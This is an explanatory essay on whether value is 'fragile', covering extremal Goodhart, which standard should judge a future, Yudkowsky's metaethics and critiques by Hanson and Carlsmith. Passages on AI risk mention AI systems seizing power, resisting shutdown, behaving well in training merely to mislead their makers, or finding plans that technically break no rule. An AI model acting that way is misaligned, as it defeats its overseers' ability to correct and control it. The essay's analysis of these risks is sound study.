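# Whose Standard Decides Whether Value Is Fragile: Original Values, Reflected Values or Neither

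## The claim that value is fragile, and who judges it

The fragility of value is the thesis that if something very powerful shapes the future by values that are nearly, but not exactly, right, that future will be worth almost nothing, even though one might expect it to be nearly as good as the best. The name comes from *Value is Fragile* (2009), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The thesis has since become a common premise in arguments that advanced artificial intelligence is dangerous. It is also a thesis in the theory of value, because judging a future to be worth almost nothing requires a standard. Two people can agree on everything about how the future would go and still disagree about which standard applies, and a different standard can reverse the judgment.

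Yudkowsky claims that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals and "metamorals" reliably and in detail. By metamorals he seems to mean the standards people use to criticize and revise their morals. He accepts that a good future may not resemble the present. He would welcome a galactic civilization of beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to share, and he thinks success would look roughly like that. If the inheritance fails, he expects a dull future, and his usual example is a universe tiled with paperclips.

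His argument for the word "fragile" rests on three imagined minds, each with almost the whole of human value and one piece missing. One lacks boredom, the human desire not to do the same thing over and over, and so it replays a single highly optimized experience until the end of time. Another has the right list of enjoyable feelings but no concern for whether they correspond to anything. It feels that it has made an important discovery, or found the perfect lover, or helped a friend, and it has done none of these things. The last mind cares about everything on the human list except subjective experience. It makes genuine discoveries, and there is nobody there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't quite know whether this case is possible, since consciousness still confuses him.)

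He adds that not every component of value is one whose loss would destroy all value, but more than one is. Summaries tend to drop this qualification. *Complexity of value*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, compares value to a telephone number. Dialling nine digits out of ten correctly does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

Yudkowsky argues that a mind without a value that repetition violates would not find endless repetition pointless, however intelligent it was. He regards human boredom, with its demand for steady novelty, as one particular product of evolution. On his account, most possible expected utility maximizers (agents that always choose the option with the highest average score on their own value function) would explore only as much as helped them raise that score, then spend the rest of time on the best thing they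 had found.

However, omitting boredom altogether is a rather specific way of being slightly wrong. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) notes that Yudkowsky sometimes makes the broader claim that mutating an exact thousand-byte specification of worthwhile happiness would rapidly reduce the value of what an AI produces from it. Carlsmith also reports an objection from Katja Grace. By the same reasoning, one could call human faces fragile, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a face, yet systems trained to generate pictures of faces almost never leave out the nose. Her point is about which errors are likely, so a mind without boredom might be a disaster and still be an unusual mistake.

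### From a small difference to a total loss

The argument that one missing item would lead to a ruined universe depends on extreme optimization, which means steering the world so hard towards one set of values that only the outcomes they rank highest remain likely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) defines this formally. The definition uses a set of possible states of the world, a probability for each state before the optimizer acts, a value function *g* that assigns every state a number, and a quantity *k* for the optimizer's power. At *k* = 0 the probabilities are unchanged. As *k* grows, the expected value of *g* never falls, and in the limit all the probability concentrates on states that score arbitrarily close to the maximum. One example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies the starting probability of each state *x* by $e^{kg(x)}$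 and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

A made-up example shows how quickly this happens. Suppose a common state has *g* = 0.4 and a freakish state has *g* = 1, but the freakish state starts out a million times less likely. At *k* = 10, the odds against it are about 2,500 to one. At *k* = 23 the odds are roughly even, and at *k* = 40 the freakish state is about 26,000 times likelier. The value function stayed the same throughout, so more power was enough to make the freakish state almost certain, though nobody would have thought to check it.

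This matters because people usually judge two sets of values to be similar by comparing them on the common states. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody tries to use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind it. In the one relevant here, extremal Goodhart, two measures correlate in ordinary cases, but the correlation fails when optimization pushes the world into extreme cases. This can happen because the measure was always a simplification, like a straight line through data whose curve shows only further out, or because the measure was exactly right for ordinary cases but the world works differently beyond some boundary.

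Extremal Goodhart differs from the milder regressional Goodhart, in which selecting the highest scores on a noisy measure also selects for noise. In the regressional case, stronger selection still improves what one cares about, but by less than the scores suggest. Garrabrant's earlier essay *Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates the extremal kind with basketball. Taller people tend to be better at the game, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, was that tall because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

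The same essay shows the mechanism more exactly with a geometrical example. Two quantities, U and V, tend to rise and fall together across a cloud of points centred on zero, and discarding every point beyond a fixed distance from the centre leaves a disc. Someone then draws points from the disc at random and keeps the one with the highest U. With a few draws, the winner tends to have a high V too. As the number of draws grows, the winner gets closer to the disc's outermost point in the U direction, where V is zero. That is V's average over the whole cloud, so exhaustive search for U does no better on V than a random draw. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, adds that such changes often come with little or no warning, so good results under moderate optimisation are weak evidence about the results of stronger optimisation.

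Carlsmith combines these ideas in an argument he calls imprecise. Within a restricted set of options, the true values and the slightly wrong values agree fairly well. Extreme optimization searches a far larger set, and searches it much harder. Somewhere in that larger set the agreement breaks down, and a world's top score on the wrong values is no longer evidence about its score on the true ones. The best estimate of its true worth is then the average over all the possible worlds in the set, which is close to zero for someone like Yudkowsky, who thinks a random arrangement of matter and energy is worth next to nothing.

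Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is conclusive, and he says its defenders need to explain more fully when and why the correlation breaks down. The last step also depends on who is judging, since someone fairly content with a random universe would have less to lose.

The breakdown doesn't always occur. Suppose two value functions never differ by more than some small amount ε on any possible world. Then maximizing the wrong one loses at most 2ε of true value, because the world it selects can be at most ε worse than the wrong function scores it, and the truly best world at most ε better. So the argument needs values that are close on the worlds people have met and far apart somewhere else. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research proposal, notes that small changes usually have small effects, although putting a minus sign in front of a value specification is a tiny change with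 the worst possible result. The harm from Goodhart's law is also conditional. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that it depends on how common very large discrepancies between measure and goal are, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the analysis to discrepancies that are not independent of the goal.

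### Worth to whom

The argument so far has described how two sets of values diverge under pressure, and has assumed that one of them is the true one. *Value is Fragile* opens with an objector who questions this assumption, suggesting that the future might disappoint "provincial human values" but that a galaxy full of agents quite unlike us might find great value in their own goals. Yudkowsky replies that changing human morals for the better, rather than merely changing them, requires a criterion of improvement, and that this criterion exists physically only in human brains. He does not claim that those agents would be mistaken about some fact.

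Later definitions of the thesis include a standard for judging value, but the standard varies. Cross and colleagues describe the optimized world as not valuable "according to the original values". The LessWrong wiki entry uses what "most of us would now consider" unacceptable, so its standard is the present view of a majority. People also disagree about Yudkowsky's own examples. Carlsmith reports that a decent number of people, including various friends of his, endorse value systems that are fine with repeating the best experience forever or with life in an experience machine (a device that supplies the feelings of a good life without the events). Some of these friends would consider a future very good that Yudkowsky counts as a total loss. Carlsmith is no fan of experience machines himself, but he thinks a universe full of such bliss would be worth sacrificing a lot for if the alternative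 were paperclips.

A fraction makes the dependence explicit. Call the values that people held before any change or copying error the *original values*, and the slightly different ones that end up steering the future the *changed values*. Let E be the *evaluator*, the set of values or other standard by which someone judges the outcome. The *retained share* is then

$$\frac{E(\text{best future by the changed values}) - E(\text{extinction})}{E(\text{best future by } E) - E(\text{extinction})}$$

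The retained share is the value, by E's standard, of the future that the changed values select, as a fraction of the value of the best future available. The formula uses subtraction and division because a value function has no natural zero or unit. Doubling every score, or adding ten to each, changes neither the function's preferences nor the retained share. Treating extinction as zero is a choice, and a different zero would give a different share. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) measure futures this way in *No Easy Eutopia*, calling a future "near-best" if it has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one, and "mostly-great" if it has at least 50%. The fragility claim is that the retained share is close to zero.

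The retained share can never exceed 1, because the numerator contains E's score for one particular future and the denominator contains E's highest score for any possible future. This assumes that E ranks its best future above extinction and that the same futures are available on both lines. The share has no corresponding minimum, and it is negative if E ranks the outcome below extinction.

When a future is judged by the same values it was optimized for, the numerator and the denominator refer to the same future, and the share of value retained is exactly 1. This is true of any values. Even a paperclip maximizer that has turned the galaxies into paperclips retains 100% by its own standard. The result follows from the definition alone, so it isn't evidence that the paperclips are good.

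### An invented example

The following example is made up and shows only how the fraction behaves. Suppose two futures are possible besides extinction. Future A contains varied, joyful lives, and Future B contains one blissful moment repeated forever. The original values include a desire for novelty, and the changed values are a copy that has lost most of that desire. In everyday life the two would rarely disagree, since nobody can repeat their best moment forever and both sets of values favour friendship over pain. An optimizer guided by the changed values, and powerful enough to bring about either future, brings about B.

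Suppose that the people who hold the original values reflect on them at length. They might conclude that novelty matters in itself and continue to value it, or they might decide that their dislike of repetition was a quirk, useful to their ancestors but of no deeper importance, and drop it. That makes four possible evaluators of the same outcome.

| Evaluator | Worth of A | Worth of B | Extinction | Retained share of B |
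|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 100 | 1 | 0 | 1% |
| Changed values | 40 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Reflection that keeps novelty | 100 | 5 | 0 | 5% |
| Reflection that drops novelty | 55 | 100 | 0 | 100% |

Each share is B's score divided by the larger of the two scores in its row. B is a very clear case of fragility by the original values, with 99% of the attainable worth lost. By the changed values nothing is lost, as the definition guarantees, so the share is 100%. The last row's share is also 100%, but the definition did not force that result. It depends on which values reflection led to, and the row above, which starts from the same people and values, has a share of 5%.

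The scores in different rows are not comparable. The 100 for A in the top row and the 100 for B in the row beneath it mark the tops of two separate scales, so they don't show that the two groups would enjoy their futures equally. The losses need not be symmetrical either. If the original values had shaped the future and produced A, a holder of the changed values would have retained 40%, which is a serious disappointment but far better than the 1% that a holder of the original values retains under B.

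There are five main candidates for E. The original values are the ones people have before the change, including any confusions and conflicts. The changed values belong to whoever or whatever ends up steering the future. Reflected values are those someone would hold after a specified process of learning, reasoning and resolving conflicts. An independent standard, if there is one, would determine what a future is worth regardless of what anybody values, now or later. On the fifth view, no standard has special authority, so each evaluator has its own retained share and there is no further fact about which share is right.

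## Judging by the original values

The simplest way to defend the fragility claim is to judge the future by the values people held before anything changed. Defenders of this standard don't consider it a bias, because a mind without values has no grounds for preferring one future to another, and the values we judge with are the ones we have. Somebody who proposes judging by the changed values instead needs an argument for them. If the argument depends on something we already care about, such as the happiness of the people who will live in that future, we are still judging by our own values. If it depends on nothing we care about, it gives us no reason to switch.

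In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky argues against his younger self, who believed that he knew nothing about morality and was ready to obey any external moral law he might discover. That younger self would have rejected the idea that the whole of morality is to do whatever Emperor Ming says. Yudkowsky argues that rejecting it takes a criterion, so he must already have had one. Even if a great light in the sky announced that pain is better than happiness, the listener would still have to decide whether to follow it.

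### What "right" refers to

The essay belongs to a series on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and what could make them true. Yudkowsky published most of the series between June and August 2008, and an index page, *Metaethics Sequence*, lists the essays in order.

*The Meaning of Right* starts from planning. If a train is bearing down on a child and flipping a switch would stop it, then it is right to flip the switch, to pull a string that flips the switch, or to press a button that pulls the string. Rightness passes backward from outcomes to the actions that lead to them. It has to start somewhere, and Yudkowsky says it starts from an enormous computation that human brains carry out but people can't write down. Given a situation, the computation checks whether the child lived, whether anyone else died, whether people are happy and in control of their own lives, and many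 other things, and "right" is our name for whatever passes these checks.

He thinks moral claims can be true or false on this account, even though rightness isn't an extra physical ingredient of events. Similarly, if you divide 17 objects into groups of five, two are left over. That is a fact about the objects even though it isn't marked on any of them, and anyone who gives the remainder as 3 is wrong.

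The step that matters for fragility concerns what the word "right" takes as its input. On one reading it has a blank for a person. To find out whether an act is right, you look up what that person's brain approves of and apply the result to the act. Yudkowsky prefers a reading with no such blank, on which "right" names one particular function of situations. The choice is between

$$R(\text{person}, \text{situation}) \quad \text{and} \quad R_0(\text{situation}),$$

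where $R_0$ is the computation that the speaker's word already refers to. Suppose someone slips him a pill that makes him want to kill people. With a blank for the person, killing becomes right as soon as the pill works, because the lookup now finds a brain that approves of it. With $R_0$ it stays wrong, since the function depends on whether anyone died and not on the state of his brain. He might well go on to kill people, he says, but something other than morality would then be controlling his actions.

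Ordinary words work in much the same way. If everyone started calling a horse's tail a leg, horses would still have four legs, because we describe that imagined world in the language we speak now.

Changed values are like the pill. They may fill the future with minds that approve of how things turned out. On Yudkowsky's account, this approval is evidence of what those minds are like, but it doesn't settle whether the future is worth anything, except to the extent that $R_0$ gives weight to the wishes of other minds.

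Yudkowsky includes in the function all the moral arguments that would sway him if he heard them, so he regards his present values as an approximation to the morality he would have after hearing them all, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent". This lets him count turning against slavery after hearing the case against it as moral progress, because it brings a person closer to what their values already implied, and count swallowing the pill as mere change. His standard therefore includes some reflection and isn't quite the original values as they stand. But the starting point is still fixed, and that is enough to support the case against judging the changed values by their own standard.

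The theory offers an answer to the philosopher G. E. Moore, who argued that goodness can't be any natural property, because it always remains an open question whether the things that have that property are good. Yudkowsky replies that "right" and "that big function" are two pointers to the same computation. He says the question feels open only because nobody can write the function out in full. If someone could, the question would become whether A equals A. This explains quite well why the question feels open, but it won't satisfy people who use "right" for a standard that binds every possible mind, since they will think he has changed the subject.

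### Is the verdict circular?

Critics of this standard often call it circular, and the word covers several complaints that need different answers.

One objection is that the result is rigged, because any change judged by the earlier standard can only look like a loss. That is true except when a change loses nothing, since the share of value retained can never exceed 100%. But the fragility claim is about the size of the loss, which the 100% limit doesn't determine.

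An invented case shows how open the question is. A civilization has ten units of resources to divide between joy (*j*) and novelty (*n*). The changed values are the same as the original ones except that they leave out novelty, so an optimizer using them puts all ten units into joy.

| Original values' score | Best split | Best score | Score of ten units of joy | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
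| *j* + *n* | any | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| √*j* + √*n* | 5 and 5 | 4.47 | 3.16 | 71% |
| *j* × *n* | 5 and 5 | 25 | 0 | 0% |

All three rows have the same copying error and the same evaluator. The retained share still ranges from everything to nothing, because the original values differ in whether they treat joy as worth having on its own. Yudkowsky claims that human value has several components whose loss destroys all the rest, which roughly means that it resembles the bottom row in several places. This depends on what humans care about, and it could be false.

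Another objection is that if humans may call other agents' future terrible by human values, those agents may call the human future terrible by theirs. A paperclip maximizer would find the best human future close to worthless. Carlsmith's *Deep atheism and AI risk* describes a less cartoonish example from Yudkowsky's story "Three Worlds Collide", in which humans meet an insect-like species that eats its own sentient, suffering children. The aliens regard this as a core part of morality, endorse it on reflection, and kept it when they became able to change it.

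Yudkowsky accepts the symmetry. He says the space of possible minds is too large for any moral argument to persuade all of them, and that a paperclip maximizer wouldn't be persuaded by one. He doesn't think this should trouble anyone making a moral judgement. Suppose three people find a pie and one of them, a psychopath, insists on having all of it. Yudkowsky responds that fairness is everyone getting a third, not whatever everyone thinks is fair. The others may be able to settle the matter by politics or bargaining, but he doesn't count that as agreement about values.

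Both verdicts can be true despite the symmetry. One future can be nearly worthless by human values and another nearly worthless by the aliens' values, but neither fact gives a human a reason to be indifferent between the two. Anyone who favors indifference would also have to argue for a standard that ranks the two futures equally.

The symmetry also limits what Yudkowsky can claim. He says that he can't give readers a morality that is universal beyond humans, so he can't present the loss as one that any intelligent observer would recognize. His phrase "almost nothing of worth" doesn't specify an evaluator, and on his theory it doesn't need to, because he uses "worth" to refer to the human function. A reader who takes the word to mean worth from every point of view will think he is making a stronger claim than he has argued for. Writing "almost nothing of worth by human values" would leave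 his reasoning intact and make the conclusion sound much less universal.

A harder objection is that defenders appeal to the original values to explain why the original values should be the ones that count. Yudkowsky's reply comes from *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), an essay mostly about belief. We expect the future to resemble the past because that expectation has worked well so far, but that reason already assumes the future will resemble the past. He imagines minds with the opposite rule, who think that the more often something happens, the less likely it is to happen again. Asked why they keep a rule that always fails, they answer that it has never worked before, which is as circular as our own reasoning.

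Yudkowsky responds by continuing to examine the rule with the mind he has, since he has no other. He contrasts this with declaring an assumption off limits. Suppose a sheet of paper reads, "Everything on this sheet is true. A helium atom has a mass of 20 grams." The first sentence implies that both are true, but when we think about how the words got there, we find no reason why they should match the world. When we think about how our brains came to trust simple regularities, we do find a reason, because natural selection would have quickly eliminated creatures that reasoned the other way. Self-examination can also lead people to reject a belief. Yudkowsky points out that people who lose their religious faith notice, while still believers, that their prayers go unanswered, rather than first emptying their minds of religion and evaluating it from outside.

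*The Meaning of Right* applies the same reply to morality. Yudkowsky admits to a "justificational strange loop" but denies that it includes any principle of trusting our intuitions or doing what evolution programmed us to do. Someone who feels disgust at interracial marriage can check that feeling against everything else they believe about how to treat people, and reject it. In a follow-up, *My Kind of Reflection*, he notes that Chris Hibbert compared his view to the philosopher W. W. Bartley's pan-critical rationalism, in which every position is open to criticism, including pan-critical rationalism itself.

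This answers the accusation that the original values are exempt from criticism, but it is a weaker defence of their authority, because part of the argument works for beliefs and not for values. Natural selection had some tendency to weed out brains that mispredicted the world, but none to weed out brains that valued the wrong things, unless "wrong" means bad for reproduction. Yudkowsky draws the same contrast in a passage that Carlsmith quotes, writing that reality "hits back" at wrong predictions, but that the choice of a utility function has "unbounded degrees of freedom and multiple reflectively coherent fixpoints". A fixpoint here is a set of values that its holder would still endorse after examining it. The child-eating aliens have presumably reached one, and a paperclip maximizer could too. The reply therefore entitles any agent, including us, to keep using its own values while examining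 them.

### An argument that applies to our own descendants

If changed values make a future worthless, whose changes count? The question became pressing in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, based partly on claims about what such an AI would want.

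*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares training an AI to evolution. Natural selection shaped human appetites around what helped our ancestors reproduce, and humans ended up wanting ice cream, sucralose (a sweetener) and sex with contraception, which would have been hard to predict from the selection process. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's preferences will likewise have a complicated connection to its training, perhaps one that is unpredictable even in principle. Once the AI is powerful enough to act on those preferences, they expect it to look for the most efficient way to satisfy them, which is very unlikely to involve a world full of flourishing people. They argue that most AIs built by anything like current methods wouldn't choose a future of happy, free people, just as most alien species probably wouldn't choose a civilization in which every home contains a large prime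 number of stones. They allow that a machine could feel joy and marvel at the universe, but only if its makers had carefully crafted it to have that ability.

These passages describe minds very different from ours, so they don't obviously need the premise that *small* differences are fatal. But in a later essay reviewing the book's central argument, Carlsmith (who was about to start a job at the AI company Anthropic) thinks the book implicitly assumes throughout that an advanced AI's motivations have to be "exactly right", because value is fragile under extreme optimization. Without that assumption, showing that an AI's motives are somewhat strange would not show that they are catastrophic.

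The economist Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, thinks the book's arguments "prove way too much". He paraphrases them as two claims. The first is that you can predict little about what a mind will want in new circumstances from how selection or training produced it, and that it will kill us because most of the things it could want are easier to achieve without us. The second is that mental states that are happy or embody value in any way are rare, so a given selection or training process is unlikely to produce them. Hanson says neither claim is specific to AI. Human descendants will also change through selection and something like training, so by the same reasoning they won't be joyful or embody value, and they will kill any creatures less powerful than themselves.

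He sharpens the point by dividing all future creatures, in any way you like, into a small "us" and a big "them". The argument is then that we can't predict what the big group will want and it will be much more powerful than the small one, so we should expect it to kill the small group and should prevent it from ever existing. But he adds that neither group will be happy or joyful by then, and asks why anyone should care.

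Hanson reports two replies he has received. Some say that AI will change faster than other descendants. He answers that human values can change quite fast through culture, and that he doesn't see why clock time should matter rather than how much the creatures live through. Others say that human desires are much less pliable than an AI's. He thinks the gap is smaller than they suppose, because culture makes people quite pliable, and he suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares disagree because they regard culture as minor compared to DNA. He also doubts three of the premises. He thinks that joy is likely to be common, that past selection or training surely predicts something about later wants, and that there may be a long period in which people can watch how AIs behave and reward or discourage it, so they don't have to exert all their influence at the start.

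Hanson's objection does more damage to stronger versions of the fragility claim. If the premise is that AIs will have values *very* far from ours, defenders can reply that our great-grandchildren will have human bodies and brains and will have grown up among people, and that no AI shares all of this. The argument would then apply to AIs but not to most descendants, although defenders would still have to show that AIs' values really will differ from ours that much. This reply doesn't help defenders of the strict fragility premise. If slight differences in values are enough to ruin a future, it hardly matters that our descendants differ from us less than AIs do.

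Someone who judges by the original values could accept the conclusion. They have no guarantee that human history will go well by those values, and might think that a million years of unguided cultural change would lose nearly everything they care about. That position is consistent, but it gives up the idea that the danger is unique to machines. It also doesn't imply that such descendants would be joyless. Whether a mind feels joy doesn't depend on whose values we use to judge it, so that part of the dispute with Hanson is first about what minds will be like, and then about what their experiences are worth.

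### From humanity to one person at one moment

The objection can go further, because the differences Hanson expects between us and our descendants already exist between living people. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks what happens if each of us applies the fragility argument to everyone else.

He notes that the usual argument from extremal Goodhart puts no limit on which differences between two sets of values count. He borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares ordinary moral life to a stretch of railway in the San Francisco Bay Area where every line follows the same route. Past a certain station, the lines separate and take passengers to opposite sides of the map. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree on much with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. With unlimited power,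 though, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, and negative utilitarians would empty it. Even classical utilitarians might split into groups with slightly different ideas of the perfect pleasure, each seeing little value in the universes the others would create.

Ordinary selfishness leads to the same conclusion. Bob and Sally each want good things for themselves, and many people who also care about their family and community are partial in a similar way. Soares predicts that the first artificial minds will be a tangle of kludges whose eventual behaviour depends on exactly how they resolve their internal tensions. Carlsmith thinks this sounds like a fair description of people too.

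If you take the argument literally, you may conclude that nobody else is fit to shape the future. The same reasoning applies to you at other times, because your values change slightly when you read a book, fall in love or have indigestion, even if nobody has given you a good reason to change them. If small differences are fatal, the only route to a good future is for you to become dictator of the universe exactly as you are at this moment, and your values will already have changed by the time you work this out.

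Carlsmith doesn't hold this view, and he is clear that Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks a great many humans would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximizer would. But he argues that several ideas common in arguments about AI tend to lead toward the view, including the expectation that capable agents will seek power, the expectation of extreme optimization, the fragility claim itself, and the belief that nothing outside a mind constrains where its ethical reflection goes. Anyone who wants to avoid the view has to reject or qualify one of these ideas, or add some further fact about people.

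Yudkowsky's metaethics blocks part of the regress. His function already includes the arguments that would move him, so a book that changes his mind with a good argument doesn't replace his standard. This doesn't cover changes caused by indigestion or a documentary's music. The metaethics also makes it harder to avoid moving from humanity's standard to one person's. When Yudkowsky says "right", he refers to the function that his own brain approximates, and when someone else says it, they refer to theirs. If the two functions differ, the two people aren't talking about the same thing. Yudkowsky is aware of this, and he hopes that the functions of neurologically intact humans overlap a great deal because they share an evolved psychology.

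### Where the regress might stop

A defender of the original standard must draw a line somewhere between the differences in values found among humans and the differences that would ruin a future. There are a few places to draw it, and each requires an assumption that isn't part of the fragility argument.

People's values may differ in harmless ways. Suppose again that the original values multiply joy by novelty, so that losing either one destroys everything, but that the changed values keep both and give joy 60% of the weight (they maximize $j^{0.6}n^{0.4}$). An optimizer with the changed values chooses six units of joy and four of novelty. By the original values, this scores 24 out of a possible 25, a retained share of 96%. If people mostly disagree about weights, a future optimized for your neighbour's values might still be quite good by yours.

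This reply assumes that any component vital to one person's values is also present in everyone else's. Carlsmith's friends who would happily accept endless repetition or life in an experience machine look like counterexamples, and so does the psychopath with the pie. Selfish values are also a problem for the reply, because good things for Bob and good things for Sally are different components, and each person may give no weight to the other's.

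Another possible reply is that the differences between people's values would disappear if people thought for long enough. Yudkowsky suggests that people who argue about what is right are arguing over approximations to what each would believe with all the facts and a million years to think. He says these final views "might be a lot closer" than the present quarrel, but immediately adds that they might not. The reply works only if reflection would lead different people to nearly the same values and the people with power would actually reflect. Carlsmith calls such convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Relying on it also changes the standard from the values people actually have to the values they would have after reflection.

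Carlsmith's most developed reply is that the future doesn't have to involve extreme optimization. In his essay on the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, he grants the fragility claim, for the sake of argument, for systems that pursue long-term goals, but argues that AI developers shouldn't build such systems. He thinks they should instead aim for systems that follow instructions and reject certain kinds of action, such as seizing power or resisting shutdown, and he expects these motives to leave more room for error.

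Carlsmith's analogy is with pictures of cats. A system with a slightly odd concept of a cat can still sort photographs well, including unfamiliar ones. If you use the same concept to produce the most cat-like image possible, you are much more likely to run into whatever is odd about it. He thinks that honesty, in a person or a machine, usually works more like sorting. An honest person rules out the dishonest options and chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action. Two people may apply the word "honest" differently in outlandish cases. If you trust one of them in an unusual situation, that difference gives you some reason to doubt the other, but hardly a reason to expect lies. Carlsmith says he has seen arguments, though rather undeveloped ones, that slightly wrong goals lead to worthless outcomes, but no comparable argument that slightly wrong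 rules against seizing power lead to seizing power.

The reply assumes that the systems' aversion to forbidden actions will hold up in dangerous situations they never met in training, and that they weren't behaving well merely to mislead their makers. An AI that also has some long-term goals may find a plan that serves them and technically breaks no rule. Carlsmith acknowledges all of these problems and says that relying on smarter-than-human AIs with alien motives to refuse power seems "extremely dangerous". One developer's restraint also does little good if another builds an extreme optimizer.

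A similar reply can be made about humans. Carlsmith observes in his earlier essay that people have always lived together by relying on checks and balances and on the limits of each other's power, rather than by sharing one set of values, so they have never had to find out what their neighbours would do as dictators of the universe. A commenter on the essay argues that if every powerful being with different values made things worse for you, ordinary population growth would too, since each new person has somewhat different values and reduces your share of power. Yet the commenter doubts that anyone would be better off, even in selfish terms, on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion.

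The comparison assumes that power stays spread out and that the newcomers have reasons to cooperate. The commenter concedes that it could fail if the AIs were warlike or formed a coalition against humans. Carlsmith warns against taking too much comfort from the number of agents sharing power, because a world divided among a staple maximizer, a thumbtack maximizer and several rivals has no dictator but may still contain very little that a human would want. He thinks good values need enough power behind them to keep them safe, which is a far weaker requirement than having exactly the right values control everything.

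## Judging by the changed values

The people who live in a future seem better placed than anyone else to judge it. They know what their lives are like, while we can only guess, and they are the ones who suffer if things are bad. We already apply this standard to our own world. A devout medieval monk, shown a modern secular city, might conclude that almost everything worthwhile had been lost, and few of us would feel bound to agree with him. It is hard to see why our disapproval should make our descendants' world worthless when his doesn't make ours worthless.

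In the comments on Nate Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano summarizes a related argument that he attributes to people like Hanson and the AI researcher Rich Sutton. On this view, humans would be better off if their wants determined how the universe turned out, but they shouldn't make huge sacrifices or keep AI systems in permanent servitude to ensure this, because they wouldn't want to be treated that way if the positions were reversed. Humans alive today have also benefited from earlier changes in values, some of which their ancestors would have preferred to prevent.

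Some of our ancestors' disapproval of our world would disappear once they knew the facts. A cave-dweller might pity us for having no caves until he learned about houses. The monk is a harder case, because he could understand the city and still condemn it. We overrule him by judging with our own values, just as a defender of the original values does when judging the future. So the example of the ancestors supports letting each generation judge for itself, but it gives us no reason to accept in advance the verdict of whoever comes later. Our approval of our own world is also rather weak evidence that it is good, because the same history produced both the world and the values we judge it by.

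### A test that no strong optimizer can fail

The main difficulty with this standard is that it makes the fragility claim false by construction, since a future strongly optimized for the changed values always has a retained share of 100% by those values. A galaxy of joyful explorers, a galaxy of paperclips and a galaxy of torture chambers run by a sadist all score 100% if each is what its optimizer most wanted. Judging by the original values, in contrast, leaves open how much is lost.

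A future can still fall short by this standard if whoever runs it is too weak or clumsy to achieve their aims. A civilization that wanted forests and accidentally burned them all down would have done badly by its own values. But we can't use this standard to tell whether the aims themselves are bad.

Judging by the changed values also doesn't help people who can still influence which values will shape the future. Each candidate set of values scores perfectly by its own standard, so the candidates tie. To break the tie, you would have to specify which set will prevail, but once that is settled, people no longer have a choice to make.

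The argument from ancestors also relied on the judgement of the people who live in the future, but the changed values belong to whoever or whatever steers it, and the two can be different. An optimizer that cared only about output might build workers that can suffer, if pain were an efficient way to direct them. The optimizer would get what it wanted, and the workers would hate their lives. In the paperclip galaxy there may be no inhabitants to judge it. The argument therefore supports trusting the changed values only when the inhabitants share them.

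### Approval made to order

Even when people whose values have changed approve of the result, their approval may not show that it is good. Imagine a government that drugs its prisoners so that they love their cells and sincerely thank the guards. Judged by the values the prisoners now have, their treatment is excellent. Most people would think the drug made the government's conduct worse.

Philosophers discuss milder versions of this as adaptive preferences, which people adjust to fit what they can get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Judged by his present preferences, the fox loses nothing by going without them. Elster asks why a society should be judged by how well it satisfies people's wants if a lack of options has shaped those wants. By that measure, the situation of someone who has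 learned to be content with very little would give no grounds for complaint.

Elster distrusts preferences that merely adapt to the available options, but not those that change through learning. Someone who moves to a city and discovers what it offers may come to prefer city life, and will tend to keep that preference after moving away, whereas a merely adapted preference tends to reverse when the options change. This suggests testing whether the inhabitants of a changed future would still approve of it if they could easily have something else.

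Anyone who applies the test no longer takes the changed values as they stand, since approval now counts only if it has the right history. A powerful enough optimizer could also produce approval that passes the test. The government's drug might make the prisoners' love of their cells so lasting that they would stay even if the doors were opened. Elster's contrast works for foxes and city-dwellers because nobody has engineered their wants to pass the test.

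The comparison with the prisoners doesn't fully hold for a mind that has had the same values since it came into existence. The prisoners had other values before, which the government overrode, but such a mind has no earlier self with a grievance. If a future full of such minds is bad, it must be for another reason, perhaps the kind of lives they lead.

### Earlier and later selves

The same question arises within a single life when someone foresees that their values will change. *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) quotes and disputes a case invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A young nineteenth-century Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise to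 refuse consent even if he later asks for it. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and regard her husband as "his corrupted later self". In middle age he asks her to consent, and she refuses.

Parfit sides with the wife. He thinks a person's identity over time consists in psychological links such as memories and intentions, and that when these links are weak enough, we can speak of a new self. The self who received the promise no longer exists, so nobody can release her from it. This gives the original values surprising authority. Applied to the future, it suggests that people today could bind their successors to ideals the successors have abandoned.

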